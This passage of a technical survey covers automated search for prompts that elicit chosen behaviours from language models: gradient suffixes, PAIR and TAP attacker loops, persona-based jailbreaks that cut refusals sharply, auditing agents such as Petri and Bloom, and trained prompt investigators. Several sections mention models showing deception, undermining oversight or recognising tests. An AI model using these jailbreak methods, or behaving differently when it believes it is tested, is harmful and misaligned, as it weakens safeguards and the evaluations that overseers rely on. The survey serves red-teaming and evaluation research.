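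A fluency penalty does not guarantee that the prompt works in the intended way. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) used EPO to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a chosen word would become the likely continuation. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the goal was for economists to find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more probable, but in the sense of a skin complaint. A search for a character can exploit an accident of wording in the same way.

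Graham and colleagues also tried to overcome the limits of EPO's single-token swaps. In one variant, a language model periodically rewrites the current prompts, and the gradient search then refines the rewrites. A rewrite can change many tokens at once, so the search can continue when single-token swaps no longer help. They report that this variant gives better trade-offs between effect and fluency than plain EPO.

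### Steering with a persona vector: RESGA and SAEGA

Saini and colleagues combined EPO with persona vectors in January 2026. Their two methods, RESGA and SAEGA, maximise

*f(x)* = −⟨*e(x)*, *v*⟩ / ‖*e(x)*‖

where *v* is the persona vector and *e(x)* is the activation at the last token, after the model has processed a question followed by the prompt. The minus sign means that both methods steer the model away from a trait. Reversing it would turn them into a search for the trait. Saini and colleagues warn that someone could adapt the procedure to elicit harmful outputs, but they do not test it in that direction.

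The methods differ only in how they obtain *v*. RESGA computes it the usual way, as the difference between two mean activations. SAEGA uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It then selects the 20 features whose activity differs most between the two groups of examples and adds up their directions, weighting each by its difference in activity.

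Saini and colleagues tested three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on sycophancy, hallucination and "myopic reward", a preference for short-term gains. The search kept a population of 100 eight-token prompts and ran for 1,000 iterations. Even one variant of each prompt per iteration would make 100,000 candidates.

To score a prompt, they gave the model questions with a good and a bad answer and counted how often it assigned the bad answer a higher probability. The table gives this percentage, averaged over the three models. ProTeGi uses a language model, here GPT-4o, to criticise and rewrite the prompt without using gradients.

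| Method | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Myopic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 80.2 | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| Hand-written prompt | 74.2 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| GCG | 62.7 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| ProTeGi | 60.8 | 44.5 | 37.0 |
| RESGA | 54.4 | 45.9 | 37.2 |
| SAEGA | 56.8 | 45.6 | 36.8 |
| Random direction instead of *v* | 80.1 | 69.1 | 53.3 |
| Random swaps instead of gradients | 71.9 | 49.9 | 51.2 |

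RESGA and SAEGA clearly lead only on sycophancy. On the other two traits, ProTeGi does about as well, and a hand-written prompt beats GCG. These are averages, and results differ widely between models. The hand-written prompt was the best method against hallucination in Qwen, at 34.8%, and GCG was the best against sycophancy in Gemma, at 58.7%, compared with 62.7% for RESGA and 70.7% for SAEGA.

The ideal sycophancy score is 50%, which means the model sides with the user as often as against them. Both methods came within a percentage point of this on Llama and Qwen. But a model that ignored the question and picked an answer at random would also score 50%. The prompts barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text, so they did not break the models in general, but they may still have interfered with reading the question. Some RESGA prompts also scored well by containing the letter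 of the other answer. A test that had the models write advice in their own words would be more convincing.

The last two rows are ablations, in which Saini and colleagues removed one component at a time. Both the persona vector and the gradients mattered. When a random direction replaced the vector, the prompts did not reduce sycophancy and made hallucination worse. When random swaps replaced gradient-guided ones, the search achieved only about a third of RESGA's reduction in sycophancy.

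A third ablation replaced the persona vector with the probability of the answers. Its results are identical to those for GCG on every model and trait, so both probably come from one experiment. It is unclear whether that experiment used plain GCG or EPO with a different objective, so RESGA's advantage over it could come from either the objective or the search.

The starting prompt affects how readable the result is. Starting from random tokens, RESGA found the prompt "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," which steers Llama away from sycophancy. Starting from a sentence produces something closer to English. "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" left the rate of bad answers at 71.2%, but the search turned it into "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which lowered the rate to 51.7%. The two prompts mean nearly the same thing, so the first one's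 failure is weak evidence of how the model responds to that idea.

These results don't show that the same search would elicit a trait as easily as it suppresses one. The models gave the sycophantic answer about 80% of the time without any added prompt, so a search for prompts that increase sycophancy could raise that rate only a little on this benchmark.

### Unreadable twins of readable prompts

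*Prompts have evil twins* used GCG to look for prompts that reproduce the effect of a known one. For each of 100 ordinary instructions, it collected 100 responses from Vicuna-7B and searched for another prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", whose KL divergence from the original was 3.7. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the same responses, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. GPT-4's guess omits the number two, which the garbled prompt includes as *két*, the Hungarian word for it.

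GCG beat GPT-4's guess on only 54 of the 100 instructions when it started from arbitrary tokens. When it started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on that guess for 92 instructions and beat the runs from arbitrary tokens on 90. So the starting point made as much difference as the use of gradients. Adding a fluency penalty reduced the number of strange tokens but made the match worse on 70 instructions.

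The garbled tokens in the optimised prompts affect the output. Replacing one with a placeholder generally changed the output more than replacing a token in the original prompts did. The optimised prompts also work on models other than the one used in the search. With GPT-4 as the judge, 75 of the 100 prompts received the top rating on Gemini Pro, a commercial model of the time, and more than half did on every other model except Claude 3 Haiku, where 36 did. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that natural prompts depend on punctuation and nouns in much the same way as optimised ones do. Optimised prompts may therefore be more like natural ones than they look, at least when they stand in for a simple instruction. The same method could start from a long description that elicits a character and search for a short string with the same effect, though the experiments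 did not include characters.

### When to use gradient search

Gradient search requires open weights and a score that changes smoothly with the input. Suitable scores include the probability of an opening sentence, the probability of a reference's responses, and the activation at the end of the prompt. A judge's rating of sampled responses won't work, because the target picks tokens at random and no gradient passes through those picks. A researcher with a rubric can still use one of the other scores to find candidates and have the judge choose among them.

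Plain instructions are worth trying first. Ho and colleagues gave three open models passages that contradicted what the models knew, such as a claim that the BBC develops macOS, and kept only the passages that a model rejected. A suffix optimised for each passage made the models accept 98% to 100% of the claims, compared with 6% to 29% for 20 random tokens. But the best of ten hand-written instructions reached 96% on Llama and 99% on Gemma, and was far behind only on Mistral, at 69%. The suffixes had a larger advantage on passages adapted from real web pages, where they reached 88% to 95% and the best instruction reached 39% to 74%.

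The suffixes also tended to work only where the search had optimised them. When Ho and colleagues repeated the question in the next turn, Llama kept to the false claim 17% of the time, compared with 81% after a written instruction. More search on the first turn did not help, but including the second turn in the objective raised the rate to 96% on a sample of cases that had previously failed. A search for a character should therefore include later turns as well as varied questions, or it may find a string that works only once.

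Gradient search is most useful when nobody could guess the right words. Graham and colleagues' benchmark includes models trained to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears, as a case where gradient methods have a clear advantage over prompting. A character that appears only after an arbitrary trigger presents the same problem. Gradient search also suits a researcher who only wants to know whether some short string, readable or not, brings a character out.

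Gradient-based token search is less useful for simply getting better answers from a model. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) observes that searching for unreadable strings has become somewhat obsolete for that purpose because models now respond so well to natural language.

A researcher without access to a model's weights can run the search on open models and hope that the result transfers. Zou and colleagues optimised several suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones. At least one suffix worked on 87% of the test requests with GPT-3.5, but on only 2% with Claude 2. Transfer got worse in the second half of a 500-step run while the loss on the open models was still falling, so a longer search can improve a suffix's fit to those models while making it less effective on the intended target.

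## Letting a language model write and revise the prompts

A researcher who can only send prompts to the target model and read its responses can't compute gradients. They can instead have another language model, called the attacker, write and revise the prompts. People can usually understand these prompts.

### The basic loop

A search for the sycophantic adviser might begin with a system prompt that tells the target to play the user's oldest friend. The target responds warmly to the restaurant plan but advises the user to hold back half his savings. The judge gives this 35 out of 100, because the response flatters the user without endorsing his decision. The attacker receives the prompt, the response and the score, and writes a new prompt with a different character, perhaps a coach whose clients pay for confidence. The program repeats these steps until a score passes the threshold or the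 budget runs out.

In symbols, the attacker *A* draws each new prompt from a distribution that depends on the rubric *R* and on the record of earlier prompts, responses and scores:

*x*ₖ₊₁ ~ *A*(*x* | *R*, *x*₁, *y*₁, *s*₁, … *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *s*ₖ)

The attacker's weights stay fixed too, so it can improve during a search only by using this record.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of the loop, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), to make models comply with harmful requests. The attacker keeps the whole history, and with each new prompt it writes a short assessment of what to improve. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation. PAIR runs 30 of these loops in parallel and stops each after three rounds, so it sends at most 90 queries per harmful request.

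With the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 requests with Vicuna-13B and 48 with GPT-4, but on four with Llama-2-7B and none with Claude 2.1. Successful searches took an average of 10.0 queries with Vicuna and 23.7 with GPT-4. GCG succeeded on 56 requests with Vicuna and used about 256,000 evaluations per request, though each took less compute than a PAIR query.

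These averages can be very misleading because they leave out failed searches. On Claude Instant 1.2, PAIR took 13.7 queries per success, fewer than on GPT-4, but it succeeded on only three requests. If every failed search used all 90 queries, then PAIR used about 2,900 queries per success on Claude Instant and 120 on GPT-4, including those from failed searches.

The "twenty queries" in the title are also for a much easier task than finding a character, because PAIR needs only one response to one request. In the earlier example of the adviser, testing each candidate prompt took 100 queries, so testing 90 prompts would take 9,000.

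### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) extended PAIR by letting the search branch. In each round of its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes four variations of every prompt still in play. An evaluator model discards any variation that is no longer a request for the original information, and the program sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's answers from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. The search ends when an answer scores 10 or after ten rounds.

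The table compares the two methods on 50 requests. Both used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
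| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

TAP did better than PAIR with fewer queries on the GPT models. On Claude 3 Opus, some of TAP's extra successes may have come from being allowed more queries. TAP averaged 116 queries there, while PAIR's limit was probably 60, since it averaged exactly 60 on Llama 2, where every search failed.

Some prompts did work on Llama 2 despite the low success rates, since Mehrotra and colleagues also cite a 54% success rate for GCG on that model. But the updated results from Chao and colleagues, which use different requests and a different judge, show only 2% for GCG on the same model. Figures from separate papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing targets.

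Two ablations on GPT-4 Turbo show that branching and pruning both raised the success rate. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with 22.5 queries on average. When the evaluator didn't discard off-topic prompts, success fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries, because off-topic prompts could push useful ones out of the ten places. When the attacker wrote only one variation at a time, success fell to 48%, even though the program restarted the search up to 40 times. Choosing among variations of a promising prompt therefore worked better than starting again.

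A search for a character could use a similar filter to check that each prompt still targets the sycophantic adviser. But a strict filter would discard, untested, any prompt that elicits the adviser without describing it, and that might be the kind of prompt the researcher hopes to find.

### Searching over characters

PAIR's attacker uses three sets of instructions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Against Vicuna, role-play alone accounted for 82 of the 88 successes. Assigning the target a role was often the best way to get an answer, even though PAIR was not searching for a character.

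Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, had the attacker, GPT-4, design characters before writing the prompts. They listed 43 categories of prohibited content, and GPT-4 wrote one instruction for each. For each instruction, it invented five characters who would plausibly comply, then wrote three prompts per character asking the target to adopt that character. Each target gave three responses per prompt, for a total of 1,935 responses per target.

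| Target | Harmful responses without a character | With a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The true rates with a character are probably higher, because the judge missed about a third of the harmful responses in a human-labelled sample.

GPT-4 wrote these prompts without seeing how the target responded to earlier ones, and Shah and colleagues did not select the best ones. The rates therefore show how well first attempts worked, and revision would probably have raised them. The 45 responses for a category took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. But the judge checked only for harm, so a response could count as a success even if the character barely showed. Each character also received only one instruction, so the experiment did not test whether the character would have lasted through other questions.

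Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, added the missing feedback with a genetic algorithm. They started with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films, from which GPT-4o had removed names and background details. In each generation, a language model blended five pairs of descriptions and reworded, lengthened or shortened five others. The program put each of the ten new descriptions in the target's system prompt, measured how often the target refused 200 harmful requests, and kept the 35 descriptions with the lowest refusal rates. Testing the 35 original descriptions and the 400 new ones produced over 40 generations takes (35 + 400) × 200 = 87,000 queries.

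On 520 requests that the search had not used, the best description cut refusals from 98.7% to 1.3% with GPT-4o-mini, and another search cut them from 99.2% to 0.8% with GPT-4o. But harmful answers barely increased, from 4.8% to 5.0% and from 3.7% to 4.4%. The searches had selected for fewer refusals, and the models mostly gave evasive or harmless responses instead of refusing outright. When Zhang and colleagues selected for harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers on a second set of requests was 45.1%, compared with 28.8% for the description selected on refusals.

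The results also show that a quick test of ready-made characters can be misleading. The best of the original 35 lowered the refusal rate to 47.5% with GPT-4o-mini but only to 93.7% with GPT-4o, yet after the search the two models had almost the same refusal rate. The search's progress also depended on the starting characters. A varied population helped more than one with low initial refusal rates, and a population of similar characters improved little.

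Some of the effect depended on exact wording. When GPT-4o paraphrased the winning description, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 1.3% to 30.2%. If the character alone had been responsible, a paraphrase should have made little difference.

Neither experiment searched for a character chosen in advance, since any character that weakened the target's refusals counted as a success. To find the sycophantic adviser, a researcher could keep the genetic algorithm and replace the refusal rate with the rubric score *J(x)*. The starting characters would not need to include a sycophant, as long as blending and rewording could produce one.

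### Giving the attacker a persona

Unlike these methods, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026), which builds on TAP, gives the persona to the attacker instead of the target. A language model invents several people, each with an age, an education and a life story, and another model rewrites the request to suit each one. The attacker then runs a separate tree search for each person, using tactics from a list. A student and a doctor might phrase the same request differently, but the target may answer either one as its default assistant. A success shows that the assistant will comply with some kind of user, but it is no evidence that the target can take on a character.

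The target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker and six personas with two tactics each, success on 50 requests rose from 57.7% with TAP to 97.3% with PCAP, and average queries rose from 56 to 90. PCAP could run six searches for each one that TAP ran, so their search budgets weren't equal. An ablation in a companion paper, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the tactics accounted for most of the increase in success. Adding only the tactics to TAP raised success by 34.7 percentage points, while the personas mainly increased the number of working prompts per request.

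### Auditing agents

Newer tools simulate a whole situation around the target model. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an auditing agent takes a short instruction, simulates the user and any tools over a conversation of many turns, and then scores and summarises what the target did. Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 instructions and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025), Petri found problems in every model. That is unsurprising with so many instructions, and it doesn't show how easily any one behaviour can be elicited.

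Petri can also rewind a conversation and write the opening of the target's response. Researchers testing whether prompts alone can elicit a character should turn off the second feature.

Bloom is closer to a search for a chosen character, because it begins with one behaviour that the researcher describes. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide its work into four stages:

1. An agent reads the description and any example conversations, and writes a detailed account of what to look for.
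2. It invents situations that might elicit the behaviour, including the user, the system prompt and the available tools.
3. It acts out each situation with the target, adapting to the responses, until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7:

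*elicitation rate* = (number of runs scoring 7 or more) / (number of runs)

The elicitation rate is an average over many situations, whereas a prompt search looks for the single best prompt. Suppose one situation in 100 elicits the sycophantic adviser every time and the other 99 never do. The elicitation rate is 1%, but a search that finds that one situation succeeds completely.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models from several developers on four behaviours. One was delusional sycophancy, in which the model supports a user's delusional beliefs over a five-turn conversation. Each model had three sets of 100 runs per behaviour, for a total of 19,200 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the situations, acted them out and judged them. The rates mostly varied little between the three sets, so differences between models were fairly repeatable under these settings.

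The comparison has two weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly indicated that they were being tested, so their rates may not match how they behave with real users. The ranking of models can also depend on the evaluator's settings. In a separate experiment on self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own work when judging, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always had the lowest rate, but the order of the other Claude models shifted. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.66 across different numbers of examples and 0.38 across different amounts of reasoning by the evaluator. Claims that one model is more sycophantic than another therefore need to include the evaluator's settings.

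Planted behaviours provide a better check, because the researcher knows which models have them. Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten unusual habits, then hid those prompts from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

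Anthropic had earlier tested three similar auditing agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). One agent wrote tests for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another held hundreds of conversations in parallel without knowing what to look for and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts. The third used conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools to look for the hidden goal of a specially trained model, and identified it in 13% of attempts.

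### Choosing the attacker

A stronger attacker can lower the measured cost of reaching a character, but a model's size or general ability does not reliably predict how well it attacks. Chao and colleagues tried three attackers against Vicuna. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78%, and GPT-3.5, reportedly the largest, on 69%. Using TAP as the search method, Morasso and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 succeeded on 88.7% of requests, far more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

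The attacker, the model that writes the prompts, can refuse to write them. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training and trouble keeping to the required output format limited GPT-3.5 as an attacker. GPT-OSS-120B refused to rewrite harmful requests for PCAP, so Llama 3.3 rewrote them instead, except for one that it refused every time. Bloom passes its first stage's account to the later agents, partly to prevent refusals. If a program doesn't record the attacker's refusals separately, they can make the target look more resistant than it is.

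An attacker may also be bad at bringing out a particular trait. One of Bloom's planted habits made the target more cheerful as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 acted out the situations, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on the 10-point scale, compared with about 6 points when other models did so. A researcher who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit was almost absent. Trying at least two attackers guards against this.

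### Parallel attempts, memory and turns

A fixed budget can cover a few long searches or many short ones, and PAIR's results favour short ones. Its successes came most often on the first or second query, and the first query involves no revision. Beyond 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Eliciting a character may take more revision than eliciting a response to a single request, since a prompt that works on one question can fail on the next, but none of these experiments has shown this.

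Starting several searches helps only if they differ. Morasso and colleagues found that adding personas to PCAP sharply increased the queries used by the two small Granite attackers without producing many more working prompts, probably because the prompts were too alike. Anthropic's agent for finding hidden goals tended to stick to an early hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised its success rate from 13% to 42%, but just four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of including a correct one. Probably the copies made similar mistakes, or the system that combined their findings sometimes missed the right answer.

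A record of failed attempts should reduce repetition, but only if the attacker uses it well. In one test of PAIR, success fell from 93% to 87% when the attacker no longer had to assess its previous attempt, and to 76% when its instructions contained no examples of good prompts. Examples mattered more than reflection in that test, but they can also steer every search toward the same few ideas. Long records also cause difficulty. Anthropic reports that its agents sometimes lost track during long investigations.

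More turns don't always make a behaviour easier to elicit. Bloom found less self-preference when conversations went beyond one turn, because the target could take back a biased first answer. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' simulated therapy conversations moved models away from their default. A sycophantic adviser might give in as the user insists or correct itself on reflection, so a search should try both single questions and longer conversations.

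### Drift from the requested character

An attacker that revises its prompts many times can elicit a different character from the one the researcher asked for. For example, an adviser who endorses a ruinous plan may be much harder to reach than one who is merely encouraging. If the judge gives partial credit for encouragement, each revision can move the search closer to the merely encouraging adviser. Shah and colleagues saw a simpler form of drift, in which GPT-4 sometimes invented characters that had little to do with the instruction they were meant to serve.

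Comparing every prompt or response with the original description catches much of this. In PCAP's published algorithm, the filter instead checks each prompt against a version of the request that the second model has rewritten for the persona, so it can't detect mistakes in the rewriting.

The situations can drift as well. When Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom no examples of self-preference, Opus 4.1 wrote a different kind of test, which was valid but elicited the behaviour less reliably. One example raised the rate of self-preference, and further examples added little. The target models stayed the same, so the increase came from the choice of situations.

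## Training an investigator to write the prompts

An attacker model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one search to the next. After using 80 queries to elicit the sycophantic adviser, it starts from scratch when the researcher asks for a gloomy lighthouse keeper. Researchers can instead train the model that writes the prompts, so that practice on thousands of behaviours improves its first attempt at a new one.

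Early work trained prompt writers to elicit harmful outputs in general. Perez and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), and Hong and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned the most. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues gave their model a description of the behaviour it should elicit, so it can be asked to elicit a chosen character. Training this investigator spreads the computation needed for search over many behaviours.

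### Predicting the prompt from the response

Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but getting the response to a given prompt only requires running the model. Li and colleagues use this asymmetry to get training data. They run the target model on a large collection of prompts, then train a second model, the investigator, to predict each prompt from its response. For chat models, they took 110,163 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The target and the investigator both started as Llama-3.1 8B.

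This first stage, supervised training, teaches the investigator to write prompts on the right subject. Shown a reply that praises a restaurant investment, it would probably write a question about investing in restaurants. But a neutral question on that subject would usually get a balanced answer, so this plausible prompt would usually fail to elicit the praise. In one test, the investigator had to get the target model to reproduce 574 strings exactly, all of them strings that a chat model should not write. With 25 attempts per string, it succeeded on 2.6% of the strings.

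### Rewarding the prompts that work

The second stage trains the investigator on the probability that its prompts elicit the response. For each response *y*, it writes several prompts, and a program computes log *p(y | x)*, the log-probability that the target would give exactly that response to prompt *x*. The program then pairs the prompts and marks the one with the higher value as the winner. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs, makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. Write *I(x | y)* for the probability that the investigator writes prompt *x* when given response *y*, and *I*₀ for the same probability before the update. DPO maximises

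E[log σ(β · log(*I(x*ʷ *| y)* / *I*₀*(x*ʷ *| y)*) − β · log(*I(x*ˡ *| y)* / *I*₀*(x*ˡ *| y)*))]

where *x*ʷ is the winner, *x*ˡ is the loser, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the training holds the investigator to its starting point. After each update, the investigator writes new prompts and the program makes new pairs.

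The comparison works even when neither prompt would produce the response in practice. A prompt that gives the response a probability of one in a million ranks above a prompt that gives it one in a billion, although a researcher sampling a thousand responses to each would see no difference. On the 574 strings, this stage raised success with the same target from 2.6% to 98.8%.

After too many rounds of DPO, performance could fall sharply, and the investigator began to write gibberish. Li and colleagues attribute this to training on prompts that had become too similar.

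### Penalising strategies already found

DPO often settles on a single trick. For an exact string, the trick is to tell the target to repeat it, which works but says little about the target. The full objective therefore also rewards diversity and fluency:

*L* = E[log *p(y | x)*] + β₁ · E[−log *I(x | y)*] + β₂ · E[log *p(x)*]

The averages are over the responses in the training set and the prompts the investigator writes for them. The first term is the reward for eliciting the response. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when the prompts are varied. The third is high when the prompt reads like ordinary text, as measured by the probability *p(x)* that the target model assigns to it.

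With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the objective has a simple interpretation. Bayes' rule gives *p(y | x)* · *p(x)* = *p(x | y)* · *p(y)*, where *p(x | y)* is the probability that prompt *x* came before response *y*. Substituting this into the objective gives

*L* = E[log *p(y)*] − KL(*I(x | y)* ‖ *p(x | y)*)

The first term doesn't depend on the investigator, and the divergence is smallest when *I(x | y)* equals *p(x | y)*. The ideal investigator would therefore write each prompt as often as it would come before that response if prompts occurred with the probabilities the target assigns them. For the sycophantic adviser, it would mostly return ordinary requests that lead to flattery, and only occasionally a bizarre string. In practice, Li and colleagues used smaller weights, such as β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1, which favour effective prompts over typical ones.

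DPO on its own can't use these weights, because its single constant β sets both. Li and colleagues separate them with a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an old method for optimising a function in a series of simpler steps. They run DPO in rounds, each starting from the supervised model. From the second round on, the reward includes a penalty for prompts that earlier rounds would have written:

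*r(x, y)* = log *p(y | x)* − λ · log *I*ₚᵣₑᵥ*(x | y)*, with λ = β₁ − β₂

Here *I*ₚᵣₑᵥ is the average of the investigators from the earlier rounds. In an invented example with λ = 0.5, an order to repeat the text has an elicitation log-probability of −1, and the earlier investigators give that prompt a log-probability of −10, so its reward is −1 + 5 = 4. A natural opening that leads into the text has an elicitation log-probability of only −4, but the earlier investigators would almost never have written it, with a log-probability of −40. Its reward is −4 + 20 = 16, so the second round favours it.

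The rounds produced different strategies. On passages of web text, first-round prompts mostly repeated the passage, second-round prompts put a list of facts before it, and third-round prompts were natural lead-ins. The table shows the results on 4,096 passages. The first two columns are log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
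|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| One round of DPO | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

One round of DPO gives the best prompts on average, but the combined investigator gives the best single prompt because its attempts vary more. The best single prompt matters more to someone who needs only one that works.

Success also depends on the examples used in the first stage. The investigator succeeded on all 50 harmful requests with Llama-3.1 8B, the model it had trained against, and Li and colleagues report the same 100% in the version published at the ICML conference in 2025. The same prompts worked on 26% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the investigator had never trained against. The first-stage examples came from WildChat, which may contain attacks written by people, so Li and colleagues repeated that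 stage with UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated by models. This change alone reduced success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to zero, while success on Llama-3.1 8B stayed at 100%.

### From an exact response to a rubric

A character has no single correct response, so Li and colleagues split the task in two. First, a model writes a response that satisfies the character's rubric. For the sycophantic adviser, it might write a paragraph congratulating the user on his eye for a good restaurant. Then the investigator looks for a prompt that makes the target produce that response.

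Both stages use the training described above. The reward in the first stage is the probability that a verifier, or judge, marks the response as satisfying the rubric. The fluency term also favours responses to which the target assigns a high probability. Without it, the first stage could easily produce a perfect example of the character in a style the target would never use.

Li and colleagues tried skipping the intermediate response and training the investigator directly on the verifier's score for whatever the target writes, using rubrics written for ordinary chat responses. The average log-probability from the verifier was −1.13, the same as after supervised training alone. The two-stage method reached −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the original prompts. The two-stage method probably does better because a fixed response gives the investigator an exact target, so small improvements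 in a prompt raise the reward.

The drawback is that the second stage rewards the investigator for getting the model to produce one specific text, though the character could express itself in many others. The investigator can do this most easily by putting most of that text in the prompt.

### Personalities from a psychiatric manual

Li and colleagues came closest to searching for characters in an experiment on personality traits. They used GPT-4o to extract descriptions of abnormal behaviour from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and made them into 3,804 test rubrics. One describes a person who has intrusive thoughts and tries to suppress them through repetitive actions. Llama-3.1 8B was both the target and the verifier during training, but GPT-4o mini made the final judgements. A rubric counted as a success if at least one of 25 attempts showed the trait.

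| Investigator | Success within 25 attempts | Average log-probability from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 75.5% | −1.226 |
| One round of DPO | 80.6% | −0.802 |
| Full method | 80.7% | −0.798 |

The full method succeeded on about 200 more rubrics than supervised training alone, and nearly all of that gain came from the first round of DPO. On the forbidden strings, by contrast, DPO had raised success by 96 percentage points. DPO probably made less difference on the rubrics because the target, Llama, had little resistance to the traits they describe. Llama readily writes in the voice of an anxious person, for example, so an investigator that can produce a plausible prompt is usually good enough. Llama strongly resists producing the forbidden strings, so success on them depended almost entirely on the quality of the search.

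Allowing 25 attempts also hides some of the improvement. The verifier's typical probability that a response showed the trait rose from 29% to 45% (geometric means, calculated from the table). This large increase doesn't change the success rate for any trait that already appeared at least once in 25 attempts. Counting the attempts each trait needed would have shown the improvement better.

The target may be able to show some of the remaining 19% of traits. The three investigators share the same supervised training and two-stage method, so they may fail on the same rubrics for the same reasons. Some descriptions may also be hard to satisfy in one written response. In a parallel experiment on false beliefs, each round succeeded on about 84% or 85% of the rubrics, but pooling the attempts from three rounds, 75 per rubric, raised this to 93%. More than half of the rubrics that failed after one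 round of DPO succeeded with more, and more varied, attempts. Li and colleagues don't give a pooled figure for the personality traits.

The later rounds may have added so little because the penalty on old strategies was weak. It was λ = 0.1 in this experiment, compared with 0.5 for the forbidden strings and 2.0 for the harmful requests. The published examples from all three rounds supply a first-person passage about being unable to throw things away and ask the target to rewrite it, as one would expect from a method that rewards reproducing a particular text.

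Li and colleagues elicited "aberrant personas", according to a summary on the conference website. That description overstates the result if a persona has to persist across questions, because the target paraphrased a character who was already in the prompt and nobody asked it anything else. Li and colleagues also didn't compare their method with a plain request to answer as someone with the trait, which might have worked as often.

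In a fairer test, the investigator would write one system prompt for the character and be rewarded for the probability of suitable responses to 20 different questions. A passage copied from one response would then help little with the other 19.

### When every attempt scores zero

When the reward comes from judging what the target writes, every prompt scores zero if the target never shows the behaviour, and the investigator has nothing to learn from. Rewarding the probability of a fixed response avoids this problem, which is called sparse reward.

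*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) trains its investigators with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). At each step, the investigator writes a group of prompts for the same behaviour, the target answers each one, and a judge scores the answers. The update depends on how each score compares with the group's average. If all the scores are zero, they all equal the average, so they don't make any prompt more or less likely. The update then comes only from a separate penalty that pulls the investigator back toward its original weights.

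If one prompt in 10,000 elicited the character, a group of 64 prompts would include a success in about one step in 157. The other steps would provide no useful training signal. Partial scores for responses that come close would help, but a refusal usually contains nothing to score.

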